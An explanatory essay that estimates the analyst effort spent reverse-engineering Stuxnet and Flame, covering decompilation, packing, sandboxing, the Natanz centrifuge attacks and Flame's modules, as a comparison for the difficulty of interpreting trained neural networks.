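# How much analyst effort it took to reverse-engineer Stuxnet, Flame, Conficker and similar malware, and what that implies for reading trained neural networks

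## What does it mean to work out what a malicious program does?

Malware is software that acts against the owner of the computer it runs on. It may steal files, hold them for ransom or damage machinery that the computer controls. *Comparing Malware Evasion Theory with Practice*, by Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, defines malware analysis as deciding whether a program is malicious and finding out what it is capable of. Attackers keep their source code private, so analysts have to reverse-engineer the finished program, which means working out what it does, and how, without the source code.

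Analysts spend little time on most malware, but they have studied a few programs at length. Stuxnet, discovered in June 2010, was a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) built to damage uranium centrifuges in Iran. Conficker, another worm, infected millions of Windows computers starting in late 2008. Flame, Duqu and Gauss were spying programs that researchers found in 2011 and 2012. Security companies and volunteers spent months on these cases and published much of what they learned, so the cases are some of the best public evidence of how much effort it takes to understand a complicated program whose makers did not want it read.

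The effort this takes now also interests researchers who study neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems. A neural network consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights, and large models have billions of them. Nobody writes these numbers. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the network's output is good enough. Anyone who has the file can inspect every parameter, as an analyst can inspect every byte of a malicious program, and still learn almost nothing about what the network does. Researchers want to read parameters anyway, because testing a model shows only how it behaves in the tests and can miss flaws that the tests don't trigger. An obvious weakness of the comparison with malware is that Stuxnet once had source code that a person could read, while a trained network's parameters never did.

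### From source code to binary, and part of the way back

Programmers write source code, which is text with meaningful names, comments and a visible layout. A compiler translates it into a binary, the machine code that a computer runs. The processor doesn't need names or comments, so the compiler drops most of them. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that much of the information about data types is also lost. Loops and if-statements become jumps from one address to another, and a record with labelled fields becomes arithmetic on memory locations. Compilers also rearrange code for speed, for instance by copying a short function into every place that uses it, so the binary no longer has the same structure as the source.

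Suppose a line of source code reads `if (days_left < 30) send_report(server);`. The compiler turns it into instructions that fetch the number at a certain location, compare it with 30, jump ahead if it is not smaller, and otherwise call the function at some other address. A disassembler prints those instructions in readable form. A decompiler might turn them back into `if (*(int *)(a1 + 20) < 30) sub_401A20(a2);`. This keeps the logic but not the names, so the analyst has to read the function and track down whatever else uses that location to find out that the number counts days and the function sends a report.

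*SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conventional decompiler works. It disassembles the machine code and rewrites the result in a simpler intermediate language. It then traces how data and control move through the program, uses rules of thumb to guess types and structures, and outputs something close to the programming language C. Many different source texts can compile to the same binary, so no tool can be sure of recovering the original. The realistic aim is readable code that behaves the same way. The rules of thumb still fail on heavily optimised or deliberately scrambled binaries. According to *Beyond the Edge of Function* (2025), even the standard tools (IDA Pro with its Hex-Rays decompiler, Binary Ninja and Ghidra) remain weak at recovering types. Shimane and colleagues date Hex-Rays to 2007, so a decompiler was already on the market when Stuxnet surfaced. Ghidra,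 a free tool, became open source only in 2019.

After the tools have run, the analyst still has the long job of naming functions and working out how they connect. *Feasibility Study for Supporting Static Malware Analysis Using LLM* (2024) used the ransomware Babuk as its test case. Babuk has 107 functions, of which 62 belong to the malware itself and the rest are stock library code that an analyst can skip. A competent analyst can get through 62 functions, but the work becomes harder when there are thousands, or when the functions are not visible in the binary at all.

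### Packed code, and running the program instead of reading it

Attackers expect analysts to use disassemblers, so they may pack a program, which means compressing or encrypting it so that the file on disk is mostly unreadable. A small routine at the front restores the real code in memory when the program starts. Packing also changes the file's signature, the pattern a scanner uses to recognise it, according to *Obfuscated Files or Information*, an entry in the public catalogue of attackers' techniques kept by the American non-profit MITRE. A harsher variant translates the program into a private instruction format that only a purpose-built interpreter can run, so the analyst has to decipher the interpreter as well. Packing alone doesn't prove that a program is malicious. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) lists legitimate reasons for it, including reducing file size and protecting trade secrets.

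Obfuscation is the wider term for anything that makes code harder to read. The MITRE catalogue has dozens of examples. Carbanak encrypts its text strings, which would otherwise give an analyst an easy first clue, and COATHANGER can store its settings in the last 56 bytes of another file.

A packed program has to carry the means of unpacking itself, so analysts usually get around packing by running the program. In *static* analysis the analyst reads code without executing it, and in *dynamic* analysis the analyst executes it in a sandbox, an isolated machine (nearly always a virtual one) that records what happens. *What Malware Actually Does* (2026) gives a typical list of what a sandbox captures: the processes a sample starts, the files and system settings it changes, the calls it makes to the operating system, and its network traffic. It argues for running samples because reading code only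 lets the analyst infer behaviour. *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 professionals at 18 companies, one of whom said of packed samples, "It's much easier to run it and let it decrypt itself." Seven of the professionals called unpacking time-consuming, and three said the effort taught them nothing useful about the malware.

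Fifteen of the 21 analysts let a sample run in the sandbox for less than five minutes. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) offers some support for such short runs, citing earlier work by Kuechler and colleagues in which samples had executed most of the code they would execute within two minutes. But a run shows only what the program did on that machine on that day. Some samples check the language or time zone first and stay inactive unless the system matches their intended target. The analyst can then make the sandbox resemble the victim's system, or use a debugger (a tool that steps through a program as it runs) to skip the check. If neither works, someone has to read the code. For malware aimed at one particular factory, reading the code may be the only way to learn what would have happened there.

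The payload is the part of a malicious program that does what the attackers sent it to do, as opposed to the parts that spread or hide it. A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it. Kushner (2013), in *The Lessons of Stuxnet*, counts four in Stuxnet, one of which let it spread from USB sticks. A command-and-control server is a computer that attackers use to send orders to infected machines and collect the data they gather. The server can also send more code after the infection, so the file an analyst has may not be the whole program.

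### Four levels of understanding

When people say that analysts "cracked" Stuxnet or Flame, they may mean that the analysts recognised the program, learned how it worked, learned what it was for or identified who wrote it. These achievements differ greatly in difficulty, so it helps to distinguish them.

Recognition means identifying a file as a particular piece of malware or a close variant of it. A characteristic string of text, a server address, or a hash (a short value calculated from the file's contents) may be enough. An antivirus firm can protect its customers with recognition alone. Gauss carried an encrypted payload, but Kushner reports that Kaspersky Lab, the Moscow security company that found Gauss, had enough information to protect its clients from it.

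Recognition takes little effort, but it can fail completely. When Flame became public in 2012, the Finnish firm F-Secure searched its archive and found samples from 2010 and 2011 that its automatic systems had taken in but never marked for a closer look. Mikko Hypponen, the firm's research chief, attributed this to attackers with the budget of an intelligence agency, who could test their work against every antivirus product on sale. Schneier rejected that explanation in *The Failure of Anti-Virus Companies to Catch Military Malware* because ordinary criminals run the same tests. He guessed that Flame spread so slowly and quietly that nobody had a reason to prioritize it. Both explanations may be partly right, but under either one, F-Secure's failure came before any analyst had tried to read the code.

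Knowing the mechanism means knowing how the program gets in, how it hides, what it changes and under what conditions. Analysts can in principle learn all of this by reading the code and running the program in a sandbox, but in practice they stop when they have what they need. Twelve of the 21 professionals in the 2021 interviews worked mainly to identify suspicious behaviour so that they could write detection rules, sort samples into families or report on capabilities, none of which requires an account of every function.

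Purpose is what the attackers wanted, and the code may give only partial evidence of it. Researchers established that Gauss collected credentials for Lebanese banks, but not why. Kushner records two guesses, that someone wanted to watch the transactions or to take the money. The clues to Stuxnet's purpose included references to Siemens industrial software inside the program and a high share of infections in Iran, which researchers found by counting infected machines.

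Identifying who wrote the program is a separate task, and many investigators never attempt it. For *Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats*, Saha, Mattei and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners who deal with state-backed and similarly capable attackers. One of them said that naming a country or group comes "right at the end, if at all", since the client mainly wants the intruders gone. Investigators who do try use server addresses, working hours, odd word choices and tools seen before. All of this evidence can mislead. One interviewee described a single company that wrote malware for around ten different Chinese groups, and another suspected that some attackers had taken over other attackers' servers. In Kushner's account of Stuxnet, the strongest evidence of authorship is leaks to the press by American and Israeli officials, which disassembling the program could not have provided.

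### The ordinary case

Journalist Kim Zetter described routine malware analysis in her 2011 Wired account of the Stuxnet investigation. Antivirus companies were seeing over a million malicious files a month, and software handled most of them automatically. A typical file was 10 to 15 kilobytes, and analysing one by hand took a couple of days at most. Stuxnet was about 500 kilobytes, or 33 to 50 times the usual size.

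Other sources give figures of the same general order. Kushner writes of automated methods designed to find up to 250,000 new malware files a day, or 7.5 million a month. The difference from Zetter's number may reflect the year, the firm or what counts as a new file, but analysts could not have read them all on either count. Most of the analysts whom Yong Wong and colleagues interviewed analysed 5 to 20 samples a week. In a 40-hour week, that is two to eight hours per sample, or less if meetings and report-writing take up some of those hours. *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) says an experienced analyst can take hours to weeks to examine one binary in detail, depending on how complex it is and what the analyst wants to know. What the analyst wants to know matters as much as the complexity. Two days is usually enough to recognise a 12-kilobyte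 file and give a fair account of its mechanism, and the purpose of routine malware is seldom a mystery, because it is nearly always money.

### How good is the record of effort?

An analyst-month is one analyst working full time for one month. Elapsed time is the calendar time from first sample to finding, regardless of how many people worked on it or how much of their time they spent. Three analysts working full time for half a year, which is roughly what published accounts suggest for Stuxnet, put in 18 analyst-months over six months of elapsed time. A longer elapsed time doesn't always mean more work, since one person working a few evenings a month for a year puts in fewer analyst-months than twenty people working day and night for a week.

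Hardly any investigators published their hours, if they logged them at all. Estimates therefore rest on interviews, report dates and author lists, all of which are unreliable. Interviewees may misremember or be bound by non-disclosure agreements, and Yong Wong and colleagues name both as limits on their study. Publication dates reflect competition as well as progress, because the firm that first announces a key feature of a famous piece of malware gets the publicity. Starting dates are just as uncertain. Counting from the oldest Flame sample in F-Secure's archive, for example, adds about two years in which nobody was working on it.

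Author lists tend to undercount the people who worked on an analysis. The American antivirus company Symantec published the most detailed early study of Stuxnet, the *Stuxnet Dossier*, which credits three months of work to many people beyond its named authors. Rival firms also traded findings by e-mail and on private forums, so some of the work behind any one company's report was done elsewhere, and some was duplicated.

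Expert judgement does not close the gap, if estimates of the effort of *building* Stuxnet are any guide. The dossier suggested five to ten core developers working for six months, or 30 to 60 developer-months, not counting testers and managers. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky thought a team of ten would have needed at least two or three years, or 240 to 360 developer-months. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least four, though both came from people who knew the code well.

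## How much work did Stuxnet take?

Dated reports from two small teams allow a rough estimate of the work it took to analyze Stuxnet. One team worked at Symantec. The other consisted of Ralph Langner, a German consultant on industrial control systems, and his employees Ralf Rosen and Andreas Timm.

### June to September 2010

According to Kushner, the case began when a client asked VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus firm, why its computers kept rebooting. The firm found a worm and reported it on 17 June 2010. The worm used a zero-day flaw in Windows to install itself from a USB stick as soon as someone opened the stick's folder. One of its files also carried a valid digital signature from the chip maker Realtek, which made it look like legitimate software.

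VirusBlokAda publicly reported the worm on 12 July. According to the timeline in its dossier, Symantec added a specific detection the next day, having previously caught the worm only as a generic "Trojan Horse". Recognizing the worm therefore took about a day after the public report. Almost all the later effort went into finding out how it worked and what it was for.

Liam O Murchu, Eric Chien and Nicolas Falliere led that work at Symantec. According to Zetter's Wired account, they eventually worked only on Stuxnet. They got some early evidence without reading much code. From 20 July, Symantec monitored the traffic between infected machines and the worm's two known command-and-control servers. Each machine sent its name, its addresses and a flag showing whether Siemens's industrial software was installed. By late September the analysts had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly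 60 per cent of them in Iran.

The program was well organized but large. Its core was a library with 21 entry points, each for a separate task, such as infecting USB drives, checking for an internet connection or uninstalling the worm. The version that Symantec studied most closely also contained 13 embedded files. The sizes listed in the dossier add up to about 690 kilobytes, more than the roughly 500 kilobytes of the file that carried them, so some were presumably compressed. The largest, at 298,000 bytes, was a counterfeit of a Siemens library. Most of the material Symantec added to later versions of the dossier explains what that file does.

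The Siemens library is part of Step 7, software that engineers use to program industrial controllers. These programmable logic controllers, or PLCs, are small, rugged computers that open valves and run motors in a plant. An engineer writes the controller's program on a Windows PC and loads it over a cable. The controller then runs by itself, so the engineer can unplug the PC. On 6 August, seven weeks after VirusBlokAda's report, Symantec announced that Stuxnet could put its own code on a controller and hide it there.

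The worm did this by replacing the library that carries code between the PC and the controller. The original library has 109 functions. The replacement passed calls to 93 of them through to the original and intercepted calls to the other 16, including the ones that read, write and list the blocks of code on the controller. An engineer who tried to inspect an infected controller from that PC would have seen a clean program.

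Later in August the Symantec team found three more zero-days, one in the Windows print service and two that gave the worm administrator rights. A security magazine had published the details of the print flaw in April 2009, but Microsoft didn't patch it until September 2010.

By this point Symantec knew how Stuxnet reached a controller, but not what it did to the equipment connected to it. Langner's team approached the problem from the equipment side. *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (Langner 2017) describes how the three men connected Siemens controllers in their own laboratory to an infected PC, recorded the network traffic and used a debugger to feed Stuxnet the answers it would have received at its intended target. The worm then sent packets they had not seen before, which contained Step 7 code. The team reverse-engineered the code and found that Stuxnet was loading malicious control logic onto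 the controller.

The elaborate checks also showed that Stuxnet was meant for one particular installation. According to Zetter, the team took three weeks to reach this conclusion. Langner published the laboratory set-up on 14 September so that others could repeat the experiment. Two days later he published a key part of the attack code and the hypothesis that the target was Iran's nuclear programme.

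Langner got only half of that hypothesis from the code. He reasoned that whoever had built the most complex malware known at the time, and aimed it at a single target, must have considered that target very important. The antivirus firm Sophos had published figures showing that most infections were in Iran. Langner could think of no heavily automated industry there, but Iran had a nuclear programme, and other countries had already planned military attacks on it. The argument was good but circumstantial, and Langner recalls that other specialists and the press mostly ignored it at first.

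Symantec released the first version of its dossier on 30 September, at the Virus Bulletin conference. After 15 weeks, the public record contained a detailed account of how Stuxnet spread, hid and infected a controller, but still no account of the damage.

### Two numbers that meant nothing

After reading the code, analysts relied on two numbers in it to work out its purpose. Before Stuxnet infects a controller of the kind it mainly attacked, it reads the controller's configuration data, which lists the attached hardware. It first looks for a particular Siemens communications module, then counts how often the values 7050h and 9500h occur (hexadecimal for 28,752 and 38,144). It infects the controller only if the two values together occur at least 33 times. Whichever value is more common determines which of two nearly identical attack sequences, A or B, it installs.

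An analyst with a disassembler can recover all of this. The instructions load a number, compare it with 9500h, add one to a counter and later compare the counter with 33. A perfect decompiler would have made this logic easier to read, but the analyst still couldn't have learned from the binary what 9500h stands for. It might have been a product code, a serial number or a setting that only one plant used.

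Zetter reports that a Dutch programmer's remark led the Symantec team to a list of Profibus device identification numbers. Profibus is a standard network for connecting industrial controllers to the equipment they control. An industry body, Profibus & Profinet International, assigns manufacturers an identification number for each type of device. On the list, 9500h belonged to a device from Vacon, a Finnish company, and 7050h to one that appeared to come from Fararo Paya in Tehran. Both were frequency converters, which set the speed of an electric motor by changing the frequency of the current that drives it.

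Once the analysts knew this, they could interpret the numbers in the rest of the code. Stuxnet checks whether one field in the messages that the devices send back is between 807 and 1210. The field is the output frequency in hertz, so the check detects motors running at very high speed. Stuxnet counts these messages, up to 60 a minute, from 1,187,136 to 2,299,104, which takes about 13 days. It then raises the maximum frequency to 1,410 hertz for around 15 minutes before restoring normal operation. About 27 days later, it drops the frequency to 2 hertz and raises it again to 1,064 hertz, over some 50 minutes. The cycle then repeats, starting with 1,410 hertz. During each attack, Stuxnet plays back earlier readings, so the operators' screens show nothing unusual.

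The dossier's revision history seems to show when the discovery happened. On 3 November Symantec added a section on how an infected controller behaves. On 12 November it revised its account of the controller code and added a long appendix of frequency-converter settings. Looking up a number on a list takes minutes, but the analysts were held up for weeks if not months because they didn't know such a list existed.

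The list still didn't explain everything. The worm changes well over a hundred settings on the Vacon converters. Symantec warned that many of its own descriptions of these settings might be wrong, and that some clearly were. A customer can load custom software that changes what a setting number means, so the manual may not apply.

Langner says the Symantec team got stuck that autumn because it lacked background in automation. By his account, it thought Profibus linked only two devices, and so assumed that Stuxnet manipulated six devices per controller. The final dossier describes up to six communications modules with 31 converters on each, or 186 devices. Langner was competing with Symantec for credit, which is a reason to discount his blunt tone, but he names a specific mistake and the dossier gives the corrected number. Symantec asked outsiders for what it didn't know, or at least listened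 when someone supplied it, and it identified the converters more than a month before Langner made his most important discovery.

### Three years, on and off

Langner initially planned to stop early, writing in a message, "I will only spend several more man-days pro bono on this project." He presented his results at a conference in the United States in late September 2010 and assumed that the large antivirus companies and the universities would finish the analysis. By his account, only Symantec's three analysts kept working, and he decided to continue when they stalled.

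Langner's description of the next stage is one of the few public accounts of how long it took to read a particular piece of the code. The counterfeit Siemens library contained the attack code for the controllers in encrypted form. Stuxnet had to decrypt this code before loading it onto a controller, so the worm had to contain both the decryption routine and the key. Langner's team found them, rewrote the routine in C++ and recovered the controller's machine code. A decompiler for Step 7 turned that into a list of instructions that an automation engineer could follow. The team then rewrote each function by hand in a more readable form, adding its own variable names and comments, which took hours or days for each attack function.

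Symantec counted 26 blocks of Stuxnet's own code in the larger of the attack sequences. If each block took between half a day and three days, rewriting all of them took 13 to 78 working days, or roughly half a month to four months of one analyst's time, which is a modest part of three years.

The team spent most of the remaining time working out what the readable code referred to. The attack code relies heavily on pointers, values that give the location of other values. An analyst who follows one looking for a pressure or a speed may find another pointer, and then another. The team could recognise certain shapes in the data but couldn't tell what they represented. By Langner's account, the team had stopped getting answers from reading the code long before pictures of the plant became available.

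The number 164 appeared repeatedly in the attack code. Shortly before Christmas 2010, Langner learned that a cascade at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, consisted of 164 centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones, and a cascade is a group of centrifuges piped together in stages, each of which enriches the gas a little further. Iran kept the exact layout secret, but the head of its atomic energy agency had once let slip that a cascade had fifteen stages. Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, had calculated a probable layout from this remark. Stuxnet contained a data structure with fifteen entries. Langner plotted the entries in a spreadsheet and saw roughly Glaser's curve, though it ran in the opposite direction.

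Langner needed another year to get from a good match to an exact one. In December 2011 he was looking again at a 2008 press photograph of President Ahmadinejad studying a control-room screen at Natanz. The screen shows rows of green and grey dots, and Langner realised that each dot might be a centrifuge. When he raised the contrast, he found faint grey marks below the dots that divided them into groups. The number of dots in each group exactly matched the numbers in Stuxnet. He published the result on 7 December 2011. The photograph had been public for more than two years before anyone outside the attackers' circle knew that Stuxnet existed. He estimates that he spent several full days and nights in total looking at pictures of the plant.

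Footage from Natanz that appeared online in 2012 helped with the rest of the analysis. One clip from Iranian television showed a box mounted inside a cascade. After several weeks of searching, Langner identified the box as a commercial pressure controller, the MKS PR-4000, and could then download its documentation.

The full account, *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, November 2013), explained that Stuxnet contained two different attacks and that nearly everyone had written about the simpler one. Iran's centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a protection system, which used valves to cut off a failing machine and release excess pressure while the others kept running. The older attack took over that system's controllers so that pressure would build up inside the centrifuges. The newer, simpler attack used the frequency converters to change the centrifuges' speed.

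Langner judged the pressure attack to be about ten times as complex as the speed attack. Symantec's counts suggest a smaller difference, with 40 blocks in the pressure sequence and about 17 in each version of the speed attack. But block counts are a poor measure of how hard the blocks are to understand, and Langner had spent more time on the code than anyone else who has written about it.

### An estimate in analyst-months

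The simplest estimate of Symantec's effort multiplies the number of analysts by the months they worked. Three analysts led the work, which began in mid-July 2010. If it ended on 12 November, when Symantec could say what the speed attack did to a motor, it lasted four months and took 12 analyst-months. If it ended on 11 February 2011, with version 1.4 of the dossier, it lasted seven months and took 21 analyst-months. From here on, the working figure is 18 analyst-months, based on a duration of six months, though the choice within that range is partly arbitrary. Kaspersky offers some support for six months. In 2012, while forecasting how long Flame would take, the company said it had spent half a year on Stuxnet. However, that figure is elapsed time and does not measure how many people Kaspersky assigned.

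Several things make 18 too high. The three analysts didn't work exclusively on Stuxnet from the first day, and some of their work wasn't reverse engineering in the narrow sense. For the February version, they collected 3,280 samples of the worm. Each sample carried a record of the computers it had passed through, and the analysts used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. This was valuable, but they learned nothing new about the controller code from it. They also spent some of the calendar time waiting, while nobody at Symantec could make sense of the two numbers.

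Other considerations push the figure up, probably by more. If five of the unnamed colleagues credited in the dossier gave half their time for three months, they added 7.5 analyst-months, though the headcount and the hours are invented. Symantec also built on other people's work. VirusBlokAda found the first zero-day, the Slovak firm ESET found a second stolen signature, and the Dutch programmer's contribution may have taken five minutes and saved weeks. A total for everyone who worked on Stuxnet would also have to include Kaspersky's half-year, even where it duplicated Symantec's work.

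The effort of Langner's team is the hardest to estimate. Langner's website describes an analysis that "spanned three whole years". The total was certainly far below the 108 analyst-months that three people would put in working full time for that long, because Langner says the work was not continuous and had no outside funding. The three weeks before the team's conclusion about a single target are easier to estimate. If the three men worked full time, they put in about two analyst-months. The true number of hours was higher, because Langner recalls that they worked almost around the clock once they grasped the scale of the attack.

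One skilled team at Symantec needed roughly 18 analyst-months, with outside help, to explain most of Stuxnet and one of its two weapons. By February 2011 the team could explain how Stuxnet spread, how it concealed itself and what the speed attack did, but it had only an outline of the pressure attack. The effort needed to explain all of Stuxnet is unknown, partly because nobody has finished doing so.

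### What stayed open, and what later work settled

Zetter's 2011 account lists a few things the analysts had not worked out, including the contents of two tiny encrypted files, one of 90 bytes and one of 24. Symantec's dossier mentions two data files that are almost certainly the same ones, although it gives the smaller as 25 bytes. The installer writes the 90-byte file to every computer it infects.

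*Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues on an older version of the worm, partly answers this question. In a list of files that indicate an infection, it describes one with the same name as the 90-byte file as the configuration for communication between infected machines, and the other as a configuration file for Step 7 infections. If the files do the same job in the later versions, they hold settings rather than a hidden third weapon. But the report gives only a one-line description of each file, without its decrypted contents.

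The disabled attack sequence was a much bigger gap, and later work largely closed it. In February 2011 Symantec called it sequence C. It was aimed at a more powerful Siemens controller, the S7-417, and was written for six groups of 164 devices, with each group divided into 15 clusters. It would have tampered with 110 devices in each group. It could not run because the counterfeit library lacked one function. That function should have built DB8061, a block of data that would hold the values the attack sent to the devices. Without that block, the analysts could list which devices the code would act on, for how long and in what order, but not what it would make them do. They found test code and unfinished branches and concluded that the sequence looked incomplete, though they allowed that it might have been active earlier.

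The missing function was not in the file, so reading the file further would not have helped. A working version was in a different sample, which somebody had uploaded on 15 November 2007 to VirusTotal, a website that runs submitted files through many antivirus scanners. No antivirus company understood at the time what the sample was. Years later Symantec recognised it as an early Stuxnet, whose internal version number is 0.5.

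McDonald and colleagues describe how that function builds DB8061. The function reads the labels the plant's engineers gave their equipment. A label such as PV-A21-8-160 would mean a pressure valve in module A21, cascade 8, at centrifuge 160. The function accepts only modules A21 to A28, which fit the module names known from Natanz, and no more than 18 cascades per module. It scores each cascade by how well its equipment matches expectations and selects the six with the highest scores.

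The attack then waits about a month, until the plant is running steadily. It records 21 seconds of normal readings to play back to the operators, then closes the valves on most of the centrifuges while gas continues to flow in. It waits up to about two hours for the pressure to reach five times the normal level, at which point the gas could turn solid inside the machines. The number of valves it closes at each stage matches the table that Symantec had printed two years earlier without being able to identify the devices. The table's only zero is at the tenth stage, where fresh gas enters the cascade and the attackers needed the valves open.

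So the guess that sequence C was unfinished was wrong. The attackers had completed it by 2007 and disabled it afterwards. Why they did so is still a matter of opinion. McDonald and colleagues think the change of method suggests that the valve attack had not fully achieved its goals. Langner argues that between 2008 and 2009 the attackers realised they were running the first field test of a new kind of weapon, and began to care less about staying hidden. Both explanations fit the code, so choosing between them would take other evidence, such as an internal memo.

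Analysts also don't know how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. This was more than usually broke, and they considered Stuxnet a possible cause. The number is close to the 984 centrifuges in six cascades of 164, but that doesn't show that Stuxnet was responsible. The older valve attack targeted six cascades, while the version that Symantec dates to June 2009 attacked by changing the centrifuges' speed. Centrifuges at Natanz also failed often without any attack. Langner wrote in 2013 that the outcome was unclear because outsiders didn't know how many controllers Stuxnet had infected.

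The dossier also left several smaller questions unanswered. One of the worm's drivers is set to load a file, oem7m.pnf, that no known part of Stuxnet creates. The installation routine for sequence C inserts a ten-byte record into the controller's configuration for no reason that the analysts could find. Symantec had a driver that ESET had found, signed with a certificate stolen from JMicron, but never obtained the version of Stuxnet that would have installed it. In 2013 McDonald and colleagues wrote that they knew of further versions that nobody had recovered, and that finding them might be nearly impossible.

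Evidence from outside the code has clarified authorship more than any other open question. The code itself contains few clues to who wrote it. Stuxnet will not infect a computer if it finds the number 19790509 in a certain place. Read as a date, this is 9 May 1979, when Iran executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent Jewish businessman. Symantec noted the coincidence but warned against drawing conclusions, since attackers have good reason to plant clues that implicate somebody else. The older version is partly based on the same software platform as Flame, which connects the two sets of developers but does not identify either.

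Journalists have been more successful at identifying who built Stuxnet. When asked on the podcast Darknet Diaries whether anyone knows who built it, Zetter replied, "Oh, we know. It was the US and Israel." Few specialists would disagree, but CyberScoop still wrote that the two countries had "reportedly" developed it when covering a congressional hearing about Stuxnet in July 2025.

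## Did Flame need the ten years that were forecast?

Flame took up about 20 megabytes when fully installed. It logged keystrokes, took screenshots, switched on microphones and copied documents, mostly on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Iran's national computer emergency response team, MAHER, announced it on 27 May 2012. Kaspersky published its findings the next day, as did CrySyS Lab, a research group at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, which called the program sKyWIper. According to Kaspersky's *The Roof Is on Fire* (2012), the attackers' command-and-control servers went dark several hours later.

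### Forecasts from several months to ten years

Kaspersky's staff disagreed about how long the analysis would take. On 28 May, Kaspersky's *The Flame: Questions and Answers* forecast about a year, noting that Stuxnet's 500 kilobytes had taken several months. TheBlaze's *One of the most complex threats ever discovered* (2012) reported the same day that Alexander Gostev, the company's chief security expert, had told Wired it could take ten years. By 30 May the company expected a complete analysis within several months, according to Kaspersky's *Flame: Bunny, Frog, Munch and BeetleJuice*. Virus Bulletin's *Flame worm one of the most complex threats ever discovered* (2012) reported that researchers expected it to take "several months at least".

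Datamation's *Meet Flame, the massive spy malware infiltrating Iranian computers* quotes Gostev's reasoning. He said Stuxnet had taken half a year and Flame was 20 times more complicated, so "It will take us 10 years to fully understand everything." He was talking about complexity and may have had another measure in mind, but he probably used Kaspersky's comparison of the two programs' sizes. On its questions-and-answers page, Kaspersky calls Flame "about 20 times larger" than Stuxnet, but the sizes it gives there, 20 megabytes and 500 kilobytes, differ by a factor of 40. Multiplying half a year by 40 gives 20 years.

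Multiplying the working figure of 18 analyst-months for Stuxnet by 20 gives 360 analyst-months for Flame, and multiplying it by 40 gives 720. The one-year forecast, with the same three people, comes to 36 analyst-months, which is twice the effort for 40 times the code. Whoever made that forecast evidently didn't expect effort to grow in proportion to size.

### What the 20 megabytes consisted of

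Much of Flame's code came from libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions written by other programmers and often published with their source code. Flame included zlib, libbz2 and ppmd, which compress data, and sqlite3, which manages databases. It also contained an interpreter for the scripting language Lua and libraries for encrypted connections. An analyst who recognises a function from sqlite3 can look up what it does instead of reverse-engineering it.

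Recognising library code takes some work, though. Aleksandr Matrosov and Eugene Rodionov of ESET took Flame's main module apart and presented their methods in a set of slides, *Win32/Flamer*. They point out that the standard tools identify library functions by comparing them with stored patterns. A different version of the library, or different compiler settings, can change the machine code enough that the comparison fails. They also counted the large amount of embedded library code as a form of obfuscation.

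Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much of the 20 megabytes the attackers wrote themselves, but file sizes give some idea. CrySyS Lab's *sKyWIper (a.k.a. Flame a.k.a. Flamer)* (2012) lists a main module of 6 megabytes and four smaller program files totalling about 3 megabytes. The main module carried compressed copies of other modules, so adding up the files counts some code twice. Kaspersky found a version of the main module that contained no other modules and downloaded them after installation. It was about 900 kilobytes, less than twice the size of Stuxnet.

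The attackers wrote much of Flame's high-level logic in Lua. Kaspersky estimated this part at just over 3,000 lines, which an average developer could write and debug in about a month. CrySyS Lab listed some 60 scripts by name. They were unusually easy to read because they kept function and variable names that a C++ compiler would have dropped. One decompiled function, `getPreferredDLLExtension`, goes through the programs running on a target computer and sets a variable called `gotMcShield` if it finds the McAfee virus scanner. Flame then uses the extension .tmp for its file instead of .ocx, presumably because the scanner was less likely to examine it.

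The rest of the attackers' code was in C++, which was harder to analyse. C++ programmers often bundle data and functions into objects. The compiled program finds a function by looking up its address in a table that belongs to the object, so a disassembler may show only a call to the third entry of some table. The analyst has to work out what kind of object it is before knowing which function will run. Matrosov and Rodionov had to reconstruct Flame's basic data types, such as strings and lists, before they could describe how the main module was organised. They found objects that carried out orders from the servers, others that ran background tasks, and others that waited for an event such as someone plugging in a USB stick.

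The attackers made little effort to hide any of this. They encrypted the text strings, but the strings were easy to decrypt. BAE Systems Detica's *Flame* (2012) describes one component with 304 encrypted strings. The analysts copied the component's decryption routine into a small tool, decrypted all 304, and could then read the code normally. The attackers also left debugging information in some files, and the program wrote detailed logs that identified each part by name. In Scientific American's *"Flame" Malware Greatly Expands the Scope of Cyber Warfare*, the security researcher Scott Borg argued that the lack of obfuscation would let dozens more states learn to carry out sophisticated attacks.

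Flame's size had helped to hide it. Malware was usually small, and Kaspersky recalled in *Lessons learned from Flame, three years later* (2015) that most people would have dismissed a 6-megabyte program as uninteresting. Some specialists still found Flame uninteresting after it was announced, and joked that "Flame is lame". According to Kaspersky, they stopped when they learned how it spread.

### The first week

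CrySyS Lab received its first samples of Flame in May 2012 and published a report that month. The lab wrote that a full analysis was "infeasible" with its resources, and that it wanted to give better-equipped teams a start. Its analysts did much of the work by running the program. In one set of tests they deleted some of Flame's files, started the rest and timed what happened, which showed that the main module ran without the deleted files and recreated one of them. They also identified five encryption methods, although they didn't know where Flame used some of them. CERT Polska's *More human than human* (2012) later described the report as mostly observations of behaviour, and gave that as the reason for looking further into the code.

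CrySyS Lab collected the names of Flame's parts without always knowing what they stood for. It printed only question marks next to Frog, Beetlejuice, Microbe and Weasel. Kaspersky explained all four on 30 May. Microbe recorded sound, Beetlejuice searched for Bluetooth devices, Weasel listed the files on a computer, and Frog infected other machines through accounts that the attackers had set up. Kaspersky listed 20 such units and could describe 15. It did not yet know the purpose of the other five, which were Bunny, Dbquery, Driller, Headache and Gadget.

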